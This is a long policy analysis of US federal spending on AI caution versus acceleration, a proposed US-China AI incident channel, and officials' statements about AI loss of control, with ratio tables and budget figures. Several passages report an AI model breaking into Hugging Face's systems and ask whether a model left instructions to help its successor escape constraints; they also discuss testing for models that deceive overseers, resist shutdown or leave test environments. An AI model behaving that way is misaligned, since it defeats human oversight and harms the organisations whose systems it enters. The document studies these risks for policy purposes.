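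1. OpenAI notices the intrusion and traces it to its own model.
2. It tells the US government.
3. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. The official reaches someone in Beijing with the authority to act.
5. Beijing believes that the intrusion was an accident.

The second step is voluntary under the incident practices that federal agencies published in October, so the US government can share through the channel only what companies choose to disclose.

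The last step may be the hardest, because an intrusion from an American company's computers looks like espionage, and a government caught spying would also call it an accident. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Kelly and his coauthors argued in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first crisis. Regular contact would help because a government is more likely to believe a warning from an office that has already sent accurate ones.

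Some incidents do not fit the channel, which Bessent described as a way for each government to warn the other about its own country's models. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so an American firm could run one in a US data center. If that model escaped the firm's control, it would not be clear that either government had a duty to warn the other.

Chinese negotiators appear to have recognized these gaps. They told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that the two sides left the specifics for November because time was short in September. According to the account's piece *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, officials would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behavior amounts to a severe loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens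 to a government that fails to report one. This agenda is more demanding than anything either government has published, and it addresses loss of control much more directly than Bessent's list.

### Whether the November exchange took place

EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange by November 17, the day before Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, so that the technology "always remains under human control". The account mentions no AI session between officials and no decision about the alert channel. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described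 the dialogue as scheduled for November and did not report that it had taken place.

The leaders' conversation most likely replaced the exchange. Bessent had said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which suggests he saw the two as the same event. Officials may also have met privately, but there is no published list of participants and no joint record. Either way, the governments have not shown that they did the work they postponed in September.

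Bessent did claim one result. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. The broader version would prevent a drone from choosing a target without a person, while the narrower one would allow a commander to launch an operation and let drones carry it out on their own.

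The difference matters to the Pentagon because of its request for collaborative autonomy and its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous warfare. The narrow version would not restrict the Pentagon in either area.

Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so for now the claim of one rests on Bessent's description. This is weaker evidence than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks use that phrase.

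Human involvement would also have given limited protection in the cargo ship case. People made every decision, but they nearly boarded a foreign ship because they trusted what the chatbot had written. The operation stopped because one of them checked the evidence.

### Political will or a gesture

Whether the US holds talks with China on AI depends on how much its leaders want them and whether China agrees. The budget does not explain why the talks started, stopped and started again, because any administration could afford them. If a delegation of 15 spends $10,000 each on travel, a meeting costs $150,000, about 1.5% of what the Center receives in a year. Biden's interest was real but produced only one session in the 14 months after Woodside. Trump's administration held no formal talks on AI with China in its first 20 months, although AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May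 2026. It then discussed AI with Xi at two more summits in two months.

Raising the issue carried some political risk for Trump, who has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China. Agreeing to share warnings with a rival fits poorly with that goal. He could have left AI out of the September agreement without penalty, particularly since he was repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted. Its inclusion suggests that people around him, especially Bessent, take at least some AI incidents seriously.

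A skeptic would answer that talks require little commitment, so they are weak evidence that a government fears losing control of AI. A government that only wanted a friendly item for a summit would also agree to them. China's list of eight outcomes places the AI dialogue between joint drug arrests and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

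Even a working channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Abiri called it a good first step and argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thought an idea that had already become policy in Washington was an obstacle to this.

The skeptic is right that the text of the agreement commits neither country to spend money or give up freedom of action. But the argument is weaker for the 2024 nuclear statement, which China resisted before agreeing to it, and it does not explain why Bessent kept promoting the AI dialogue in November when he could have let it fade after the September headlines. The evidence is consistent with a small group of senior officials wanting protection against accidents, and a president allowing it as long as it does not slow American companies down.

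The next steps would reveal more, because some of them are difficult. Naming an office to answer the channel and sending a test message would be easy, so further delay would be hard to excuse. To agree on a threshold, each country would have to admit which kinds of failure it expects from its own models. Requiring American companies to report incidents would give Washington information to pass on, but it would ask more of the industry than the administration has been willing to so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

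## How large the gap is and why it is hard to measure

Published figures give ratios of spending on caution to spending on acceleration that range from 1:50 to 1:11,250. Much of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of totals, such as a yearly budget with a multi-year sum. Correcting for this usually narrows the gap, but even with the most generous yearly count of spending on caution, spending on acceleration is about 12 times as large.

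The table below uses the figures as officials announced them and counts spending on caution in three ways. The narrow count is the Center's $10 million maximum for fiscal 2026. The middle count is the $55 million minimum for all of NIST's AI work. The broad count adds to the middle one $15 million for AI Forge, the upper estimate of its yearly awards, and $33 million on the assumption that interpretability, control and robustness get 5% of the AI research money the administration requested for the NSF. The broad total is $103 million, or roughly $100 million.

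| Acceleration spending | Center only, $10 million | All NIST AI work, $55 million | Broad count, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, $5 billion | 1 to 500 | 1 to 91 | 1 to 50 |
| Pentagon autonomy request for 2026, $13.4 billion | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 244 | 1 to 134 |
| Pentagon AI and autonomy request for 2027, $112.5 billion | 1 to 11,250 | 1 to 2,045 | 1 to 1,125 |

Every ratio in the table is flawed. The 1 to 1,340 ratio compares money Congress provided with money the Pentagon only requested, and the request includes remotely operated vehicles that may contain little AI.

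### Comparisons that others have made

The government does not appear to publish a total for what it spends on preventing AI loss of control or on speeding AI up. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, blamed the lack of standardized and timely reporting, and noted that continuing resolutions make individual programs even harder to follow (SCSP, 2024). NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, divides its AI figures into "Core AI," for projects mainly about AI, and "AI Crosscut," for projects mainly about something else. A grant for detecting deception in models and a grant for making models more capable would both be Core AI.

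Advocates have made their own comparisons, most of which set public safety money against private investment. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared government funding announced for AI safety institutes and found that the United States had committed the least, behind Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. It also compared these sums with private AI investment in each country. The totals covered different lengths of time, and the group assumed five years for the European Union, which had not given a period. On a yearly basis, it rated the American figure "middling at best". Earlier that year, the group's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* had compared the $65 million that President Biden requested for AI at the Commerce Department with the billions that companies were investing. Congress then provided none of the increase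 that Biden sought for NIST, so the actual gap was wider than the one the group had criticized.

The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on the Center to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government's budget. This is hard to reconcile with the British institute's budget of about $80 million, because it would require the American government's budget to be more than ten times Britain's, while the American economy is about eight times as large. IFP probably started from a higher British figure. Scaling the $80 million by economic output gives about $620 million, as calculated earlier.

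*AI-Military Integration Under President Trump* (Chaudhry, 2025) estimates that defense receives 20 to 50 times more government AI funding than other sectors. In the contract data that Denford and colleagues collected, the Defense Department accounts for about 82 times as much potential contract value as all other agencies combined, but only about three times as many contracts. These comparisons don't separate spending to prevent loss of control from spending to speed AI up, since a defense contract can pay for either.

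### Work that serves both aims

The Center's money is the clearest case of spending with two purposes, since NIST wants a larger Center partly to speed up AI. If half of the Center's $10 million counts as acceleration, the table's ratio of 1 to 1,340 becomes 1 to 2,680. About $2 million of the Center's work deals directly with loss of control, according to a rough estimate based on its publications. Counting only that work makes the ratio 1 to 6,700.

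Security tests also serve both caution and acceleration. A test of whether an agent obeys instructions planted in an email protects the public, and it also makes a bank more confident about buying the agent. Interpretability research could expose a hidden aim in a model, or it could help engineers find out why the model fails at a task and improve it. DARPA wants both from AI Forge. Counting AI Forge's $15 million as acceleration would reduce the broad count of caution spending to $85 million and change the ratio from 1:134 to 1:158.

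Export controls are harder to classify. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China slow AI development there and protect the American lead, so they could count as caution, competition or both. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models held back an American company. The table omits both kinds of control because neither has a meaningful dollar figure, so their classification doesn't affect the ratios.

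A small error matters far more on the caution side than on the acceleration side. Adding $5 million to $13.4 billion makes no visible difference, but taking it from $10 million doubles the gap. The reverse is also true, because a tiny share of the Pentagon's money would swamp the Center's budget. Suppose 1% of the autonomy request paid for tests of whether the machines behave safely:

- Caution: $10 million + $134 million = $144 million
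- Acceleration: $13,400 million − $134 million = $13,266 million
- Ratio: 1 to 92

One percent is a modest guess for testing in a program that builds aircraft and boats. But most of that testing would check whether a drone flies and navigates properly, which is ordinary engineering rather than a precaution against loss of control.

The acceleration side also includes spending that only loosely belongs there. Sherman reported an analysis that found the $13.4 billion by searching budget documents for "autonomy," "autonomous" and "remotely operated," and the last term would match a boat that a sailor steers from shore. If only the $1.2 billion for software and for making the systems work together counts, the ratio falls to 1 to 120.

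Budget labels don't settle which spending counts as speeding AI up either. The Pentagon put its 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under research and development. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported an official's explanation that drone designs now change within weeks, and that the Pentagon can buy items with research money as long as it does not buy large lots of one thing. Another official told reporters that all the money for drones and counter-drone weapons was going into existing systems and technologies. That spending would spread the use of AI without necessarily making it more capable, so someone worried mainly about the power of future models would leave much of it out of the comparison.

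### Requests and appropriations

A President can request any sum, which makes requests a poor basis for comparison with money an agency already has. For example, the administration requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, or 5,460 times the Center's yearly allocation. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provides $1 billion, which is 100 times the allocation. The group actually received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, about 23 times the allocation.

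Most of the difference depends on the second reconciliation law. By August, three of the four defense committees had released bills that kept to the administration's regular request and did not address the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation, according to McDougal's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). McDougal also reported that discussions had begun on a smaller package. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* called the fate and size of the reconciliation money uncertain.

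Congress can also save an administration request for one-time mandatory money by moving it into annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* does this for nearly $69 billion. Much of that money appears to be for munitions and missile defense, so the AI requests may not get the same treatment.

The fairest comparison sets one request against another for the same year. The administration requested $27 million for the Center in fiscal 2027:

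- Against the full $112.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems: 1 to 4,167
- Against the $27.3 billion that does not depend on reconciliation: 1 to 1,011

Whether the gap is growing depends on the same reconciliation law. The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems rose from $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026 to $54.0 billion in 2027. Even if Congress gave the Center its whole increase, that would widen the gap from 1 to 1,340 to 1 to 2,000. Without reconciliation, funding for autonomous systems would be about $14.8 billion, and the gap would narrow to 1 to 548. If Congress also refused the Center's increase, the gap would be 1 to 1,480, slightly wider than in 2026.

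### Ceilings and payments

Contract announcements overstate spending to speed up AI even more than requests do. The AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted had a potential value 9,180 times the Center's $10 million, but agencies had obligated only about 8% of that value.

Those obligations, spread over about 30 months, come to roughly $2.9 billion a year. NIST obligated $38.2 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2025, which gives a ratio of 1 to 75. This may be the best single comparison available, since both figures are for money that agencies committed. However, the contract data leave out the grants through which the NSF and the NIH support most of their research, and NIST's figure includes general work on measurement.

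In one comparison, the gap disappears when only recorded awards are counted. The ceilings of the Pentagon's four agreements with frontier companies add up to 80 times the Center's yearly allocation, but the recorded awards total less than that allocation. The claim that the government pays the leading AI companies vastly more than it pays the Center, which examines them, has to rely on ceilings or on payments that are not public.

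### One year and several years

If the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is spread over several years, the ratio of caution spending to Genesis spending changes from 1:500 to 1:250 over two years or 1:125 over four. Using the broad count of caution spending, the four-year ratio is 1:12.5.

Counting only new money is reasonable as long as the rule applies to both sides. Defenders of the Genesis Mission could argue that most of its money would have gone to science anyway. Its clearest new money is the $265 million from the 2025 reconciliation law, about 27 times the Center's yearly allocation. On the caution side, the Institute's first $10 million would count as zero because it came from NIST's other laboratories.

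One-time funding also makes the Center's budget hard to measure. IFP put the budget at $15 million for fiscal 2026 by counting half of the Technology Modernization Fund award, though it acknowledged that the award predated the Center's present duties and had a narrower purpose. Including that money changes the ratio of the Center's budget to the autonomy request from 1:1,340 to 1:893.

### Loans, tax relief and secret programs

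A loan can be counted at its face value or at its expected cost, and the choice can change the result tenfold. The House defense bill provides $216 million to support $2.16 billion in loans from the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in industries that the Pentagon considers critical. The Center's $10 million is about 1/22 of the cost and 1/216 of the face value. Only part of the money would go to AI companies.

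Tax relief probably adds more than loans do. The immediate write-off for new equipment costs about $36 billion a year on average, across all industries. If a tenth of that went to data centers and other AI equipment, which is only an assumption, it would add $3.6 billion a year and widen the ratio from 1 to 1,340 to about 1 to 1,700.

Some of the spending on both loss of control and speeding AI up is classified. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request could have raised research funding for classified programs by $7.5 billion. If a tenth of that increase were for AI, the ratio of loss-of-control spending to spending on speeding AI up would widen only from 1:1,340 to 1:1,415. The NSA and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency also run classified tests of frontier models, at a cost that is secret. If those tests cost $50 million a year and all of it counted toward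 loss of control, the ratio would narrow to 1:223. Classified testing could therefore change the comparison more than classified Pentagon research, but the known tests concern hacking and nuclear dangers and would add little to the loss-of-control total.

### Private money

Companies pay for most AI development, and federal spending on ordinary AI research, like federal spending on safety, looks small next to their investment. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cited an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the National AI Research Resource. That federal program gives researchers access to AI computing and data. Lawfare also reported that a national commission had called for $32 billion in nondefense AI research by fiscal 2026 and that the government had invested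 about a tenth of that.

On the safety side, Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, reported that 11 major US safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, less than the frontier laboratories spend in a day. If that is right, the laboratories spend at least $48.5 billion a year. Treating the 11 organizations as separate from the Center, the calculation with private money on both sides is:

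- Caution: $10 million + $133 million = $143 million
- Acceleration: $13.4 billion + $48.5 billion = $61.9 billion
- Ratio: 1 to 433

This leaves out what the laboratories spend on making their own models safe, which could easily exceed all other spending on caution. If they spent 2% of their budgets on it, that would be $970 million, and the ratio would be 1 to 55. The true share could be higher or lower, and it depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can describe that work as safety or as product development.

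Private money belongs in an estimate of how well anyone is protected against loss of control, but not in a comparison of what the government has done. Counting Stargate's $500 billion as federal would give a ratio of 1 to 50,000, which would reflect private investment in data centers.

### Why equal effort would not cost equal sums

Even a perfect count would be misleading, because testing and building AI require spending on different things. Money for testing goes mainly to staff. IFP estimated that a Center able to carry out everything the Action Plan asks of it would need $84 million a year. Of that, $52 million would go to the four main kinds of work, enough for about 150 people at about $350,000 each, including overhead. Support staff, contracts and other costs make up most of the rest. IFP set computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead.

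Spending to speed AI up goes to chips, buildings and vehicles. Epoch AI estimates that data center capacity at the Stargate site in Milam costs about $38 million per megawatt. IFP's entire $84 million would buy a little over two of the 857 megawatts planned there, but the same money could double or triple what the government knows about frontier models.

Testing costs also grow with the number of different models, while purchases grow with the number of copies. Suppose the Pentagon spends $5 million testing the software for a new drone that costs $50,000:

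- With 1,000 drones, the purchase costs $50 million, and the ratio is 1 to 10.
- With 100,000 drones, the purchase costs $5 billion, and the ratio is 1 to 1,000.

The software and the testing are the same in both cases. A fault in a larger fleet would do more damage, which justifies more careful testing, but hardly 100 times as much testing. A government could therefore be just as careful as before while the ratio became much worse.

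Equal spending is not a sensible goal. At $350,000 a person, $13.4 billion would pay for more than 38,000 testers, while the $133 million that Air Street Press counted would employ about 380. A better question is how much the job would cost if someone did it properly. There are several answers:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly cost | Share that $10 million covers |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, minimal version | $26 million | 38% |
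| IFP, all assigned tasks | $84 million | 12% |
| FAS | $67 million to $155 million | 6% to 15% |
| Representative Obernolte | Close to $100 million | About 10% |
| British institute's actual budget | About $80 million | About 12% |

The FAS figure comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an enlarged Center. The proposal also includes $155 million to $275 million in setup costs and calls for dedicated, high-security computing facilities, so testing the most dangerous capabilities can require expensive buildings. Obernolte gave his estimate at a July hearing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, but conceded elsewhere that nobody could yet know the exact need.

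Everyone who proposed these budgets wants a larger Center, so their estimates may be high. But they reached similar figures by different methods, and Britain's actual spending falls within the same range. The estimates also cover much more than loss of control. IFP's $84 million includes work on international standards and on foreign companies' models, and only a small team would help DARPA with research on interpretability and control.

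### Rules and agreements without a price

Some of the government's strongest actions do not appear in any spending total. The main cost of the June 2026 export controls fell on Anthropic and its customers, and companies bore the cost of complying with Biden's 2023 reporting duty. In a comparison based on appropriations, both measures would count as about zero, and the talks with China as little more.

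Some measures that speed AI up also require no federal spending. In the earlier illustration, a permit that arrived six months sooner was worth $400 million to a company, or 40 years of the Center's allocation. On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump issued a memorandum directing every part of the national security establishment to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that funding had not kept up with the Pentagon's ambitions. Officials issue unfunded orders for both safety and speed, and both kinds deserve the same skepticism.

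### What holds on every count

The table below gathers the corrections that move the ratio most.

| Change to the count | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Center's direct work on loss of control | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 6,700 |
| Only the software in the 2026 autonomy request | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 120 |
| 1% of the autonomy request treated as safety testing | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 92 |
| No money that needs a second reconciliation law | 1 to 4,167 | 1 to 1,011 |
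| Yearly commitments instead of contract ceilings | 1 to 9,180 | 1 to 288 |
| Genesis Mission spread over two to four years | 1 to 500 | 1 to 125 to 1 to 250 |
| An assumed $50 million of secret model testing | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 223 |
| Private money on both sides, without the laboratories' own safety work | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 433 |

Federal spending to accelerate AI is at least ten times federal spending on caution under any of the yearly totals. Even with the broad $100 million figure for caution and only the $2.9 billion a year in contract commitments for acceleration, about 48% of those commitments would have to be for safety to make the two equal. The public record contains no evidence of a share close to that.

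The Center's $10 million is also below every estimate of what its work would cost, including IFP's minimal version. This finding is more reliable than any ratio of caution to acceleration spending because it does not depend on what counts as acceleration. Under any definition of caution, only a small part of the identifiable money goes to work on AI systems escaping control. The rest goes mainly to work on misuse, security and general measurement.

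The government spends tens to hundreds of times as much on accelerating AI as on safety. Claims that it spends thousands of times as much rely on budget requests, contract ceilings or a very narrow definition of safety. Claims about whether the gap is growing are also uncertain. It widened between 2024 and 2026 because the Center's allocation stayed flat while contract commitments grew quickly, but some of that growth may come from agencies putting "AI" in more contract descriptions. Congress could still widen or narrow the gap for 2027.

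### Better measures than dollars

The number of trained staff would be a more useful measure than appropriations, because the Center needs money mostly to hire people who can examine a model, and those people are scarce. CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a few companies. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even typical AI specialists, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. A larger appropriation could therefore go unspent if the Center cannot hire. NIST wants 34 new positions in fiscal 2027, compared with the 150 or so that IFP's estimate implies. An annual count of technical staff and departures would show whether the government can do the work. ABC News reported departures from the Center but did not say how many people remain.

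The number of models tested before release would measure what the staff achieve, but the Center has published detailed results for only two such tests, both in late 2024. A yearly figure would need a denominator, such as all major models that American companies released, and some indication of how thorough each test was, since two days of access should not count the same as 30. A simple count is not enough, IFP explained, because a model's performance increasingly depends on the software tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find its full abilities, and they may have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn how it reached an answer.

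For loss of control, the most informative number would be how many of those tests looked for a model that deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or tries to leave its test environment. Suppose companies released eight major models in a year, and the Center tested six before release but looked for these behaviors in only two. The score would be two out of eight, regardless of the Center's budget. Publishing it would not reveal any company's secrets.

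Legal powers are the third thing to track, because an expert tester with no right of access depends on companies' goodwill.

| Federal power over a developer | Mid-2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of its safety tests | Yes | No |
| Require access to an unreleased model | No | No |
| Stop or delay a release | Untried | Used once, through export controls of disputed legality |
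| Require a report when an agent escapes | No | No |

By this measure, since 2024 the government has lost one clear power that bore directly on loss of control. It has gained a disputed one that would be of little use against a model that escaped at an American laboratory. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but only after the model has escaped.

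## What officials said about loss of control

President Biden's officials warned that AI could lead to catastrophe and asked Congress for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work. President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but his administration asked Congress to more than double the Center's budget. Some of the most direct public statements about loss of control came from members of Congress, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

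| Date | Speaker | On the danger | On money or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | Ambition could lead to "our own undoing" | Safety work builds trust and speeds adoption |
| January 2025 | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | The next few years could bring catastrophe | Government needs a new relationship with AI companies |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | He came to discuss opportunity, not safety | Too much regulation could kill the industry |
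| January 2026 | Michael Kratsios, science adviser | "Responsible boldness" instead of fear | Too much attention to evaluating a few frontier models |
| July 2026 | Kratsios | Nothing in his answer | The Center "can certainly benefit from more resources" |
| July 2026 | Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican | "Loss of control at OpenAI" | The Center needs close to $100 million a year |
| September 2026 | President Trump | Fears of an AI takeover are a hoax | Companies should police themselves |

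### Warnings under Biden

Raimondo, who oversaw the Center as commerce secretary, gave her strongest warning to a sympathetic audience at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. She urged officials not to let ambition make them sleepwalk into "our own undoing", a phrase that could refer to loss of control or almost any other disaster.

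In his last days in office, Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. But the harms he listed were the spread of lethal weapons to many more people, job losses and a flood of misinformation, which are misuse and disruption rather than loss of control. He also worried about losing to China. Three months earlier, when he presented the 2024 memorandum, he had urged the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

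Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, explained how the administration reconciled safety measures with speeding AI up. On a New York Times podcast in March 2025, after leaving government, he said he expected extraordinarily capable systems soon, and argued that the right amount of safety work makes people adopt a technology faster, as it had with railroads. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made a similar case, as did NIST under Trump when it sought to expand its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

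### The Trump administration before the break-in

Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, although he added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns. He also told governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect those companies from competitors. Similarly, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center in June 2025, he condemned regulation in the name of national security.

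In an interview that May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not dismiss the scenario, but he said he did not know whether the government could pause, because China might not pause too.

David Sacks, the investor who ran AI policy at the White House until March 2026, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong.

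Kratsios gave the fullest account of the administration's priorities at a House hearing on January 14, 2026. According to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2026), *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, he called turning the safety institute into a center for standards and innovation an important step and complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He argued that most businesses will use smaller models adapted to a particular job, so NIST should develop ways for a bank or hospital to measure its own. This is sensible advice for preventing ordinary faults but a much weaker response to loss of control, because the frontier models he wanted to emphasize less are the ones most likely to have the skills to evade their operators.

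At the same hearing Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked what the government should do to reduce AI's risks. Kratsios replied that NIST and the Center should develop better measurement so that the public could trust the models it uses.

Kratsios told the January hearing that AI was the only research area where the President's budget kept proposed funding steady. He also described the Genesis Mission as the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo program. Spending figures don't support that comparison, since Genesis amounts to about 1% of yearly federal research spending, while NASA took about 4% of the entire federal budget at Apollo's peak. Officials can therefore exaggerate spending to speed AI up as well as concern about its dangers.

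In June 2026 the administration still presented the removal of restraints as an achievement. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order that set up voluntary testing, the White House boasted of eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

### Kratsios on the Center's money

Kratsios returned to the House science committee on July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Obernolte asked whether the Center had adequate resources, and Kratsios said it could certainly benefit from more. According to FedScoop, he explained that people who can test advanced models earn far more in private companies, and that he wanted the government to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

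Kratsios made the remark soon after the break-in, but he was supporting the administration's existing request to Congress for $27 million for the Center and did not name a larger sum. Most of the requested increase was for testing American and foreign models, although he had said in January that this kind of work received too much emphasis.

Unlike him, Obernolte presented the money as protection against loss of control, telling him that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent the Center's mission was.

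### The President's September posts

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump responded two days later with six posts on his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quoted him dismissing as a hoax the idea that "AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". He added that robots would not march into American cities and that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

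The posts attack the most extreme form of loss of control. The phrase "threat to human existence" in CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* is the network's, not Trump's. Someone could think a robot invasion absurd and still worry about an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Trump didn't distinguish between the two in the remarks AFP quoted, even though OpenAI had disclosed a real break-in less than two months earlier.

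Trump also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). In Paris, Vance had suspected that large companies want rules because rules help them. Trump instead suspected that these rules would ruin the companies, which makes the executives' request harder to explain as self-interest. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the President.

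On September 19 Trump announced an "AI Force", which he later launched as the Super Intelligence Force, and again called the fears a hoax. He promised that the government would not "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry" (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). It would look for bad behavior through the existing criminal and civil courts.

Courts are better suited to handling misuse than loss of control. A prosecutor usually has to show that a person intended a crime, and there may be no such person when an AI agent breaks into a network without instructions. A victim could sue the company for negligence, but only after the damage. Sacks had taken a similar line three days before, when he told a Politico conference that any discussion of AI regulation should start from the laws that already apply, according to ABC News' *Trump says he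 will form new 'AI Force'* (2026).

Trump's actions later that month were more cautious than his posts. He agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for alerts about AI incidents, and on September 29 he signed the companies' voluntary accord. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord also states that, "over time", "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

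Trump undercut both measures the same day. He said he would never stifle AI's growth, and he said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The accord is therefore stronger evidence that the White House felt it had to respond to public alarm than that Trump had changed his mind.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House mentioned it in a statement to the Associated Press, which ABC News carried on November 8, but the article does not give the date of the request or the due date. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, has already argued publicly that new rules may be unnecessary. The report could still matter, because Trump would find it harder to dismiss a finding of serious risk from this council than one from Anthropic.

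### Requests from both parties in Congress

Members of both parties on the House science committee support a larger Center. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, favored more than the $20 million a year in the June bill, as Obernolte did, but did not want a dispute over the amount to slow the bill, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for Obernolte's $100 million.

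The officials differ more in their concerns than in the figures they give. At the January hearing, Lofgren said the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Her examples were sexual images made with xAI's chatbot and cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide. These problems of misuse and faulty products are urgent, but a Center funded to deal with them might do little about systems that evade control.

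The July break-in led several members to address that danger directly:

- Within two days, House members had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In August House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.
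- Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a pending AI bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

A kill switch would give the government a power it lacks, but the government could use it only if the company noticed the problem and the switch worked.

House Democrats also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. Stanciuc reported that only Speaker Johnson could make that happen, and Johnson's support for Trump's posts five weeks later suggests he had little interest in helping. Since the midterm elections, Lofgren is expected to lead the science committee in the new Congress, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). As chair, she could call hearings and advance a bill on the Center.

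### Audiences and incentives

All these speakers had reasons to choose their words. Trump posted as warnings about AI were pushing stocks down, seven weeks before an election in which data centers were a major issue. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development*, he also described the concerns as a hoax in a call with Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. A president trying to calm voters and investors would say the same things whether or not he privately worried about AI. The posts are much better evidence of what he will allow than of what he believes, because agency heads know that a proposal to slow the industry would publicly contradict him.

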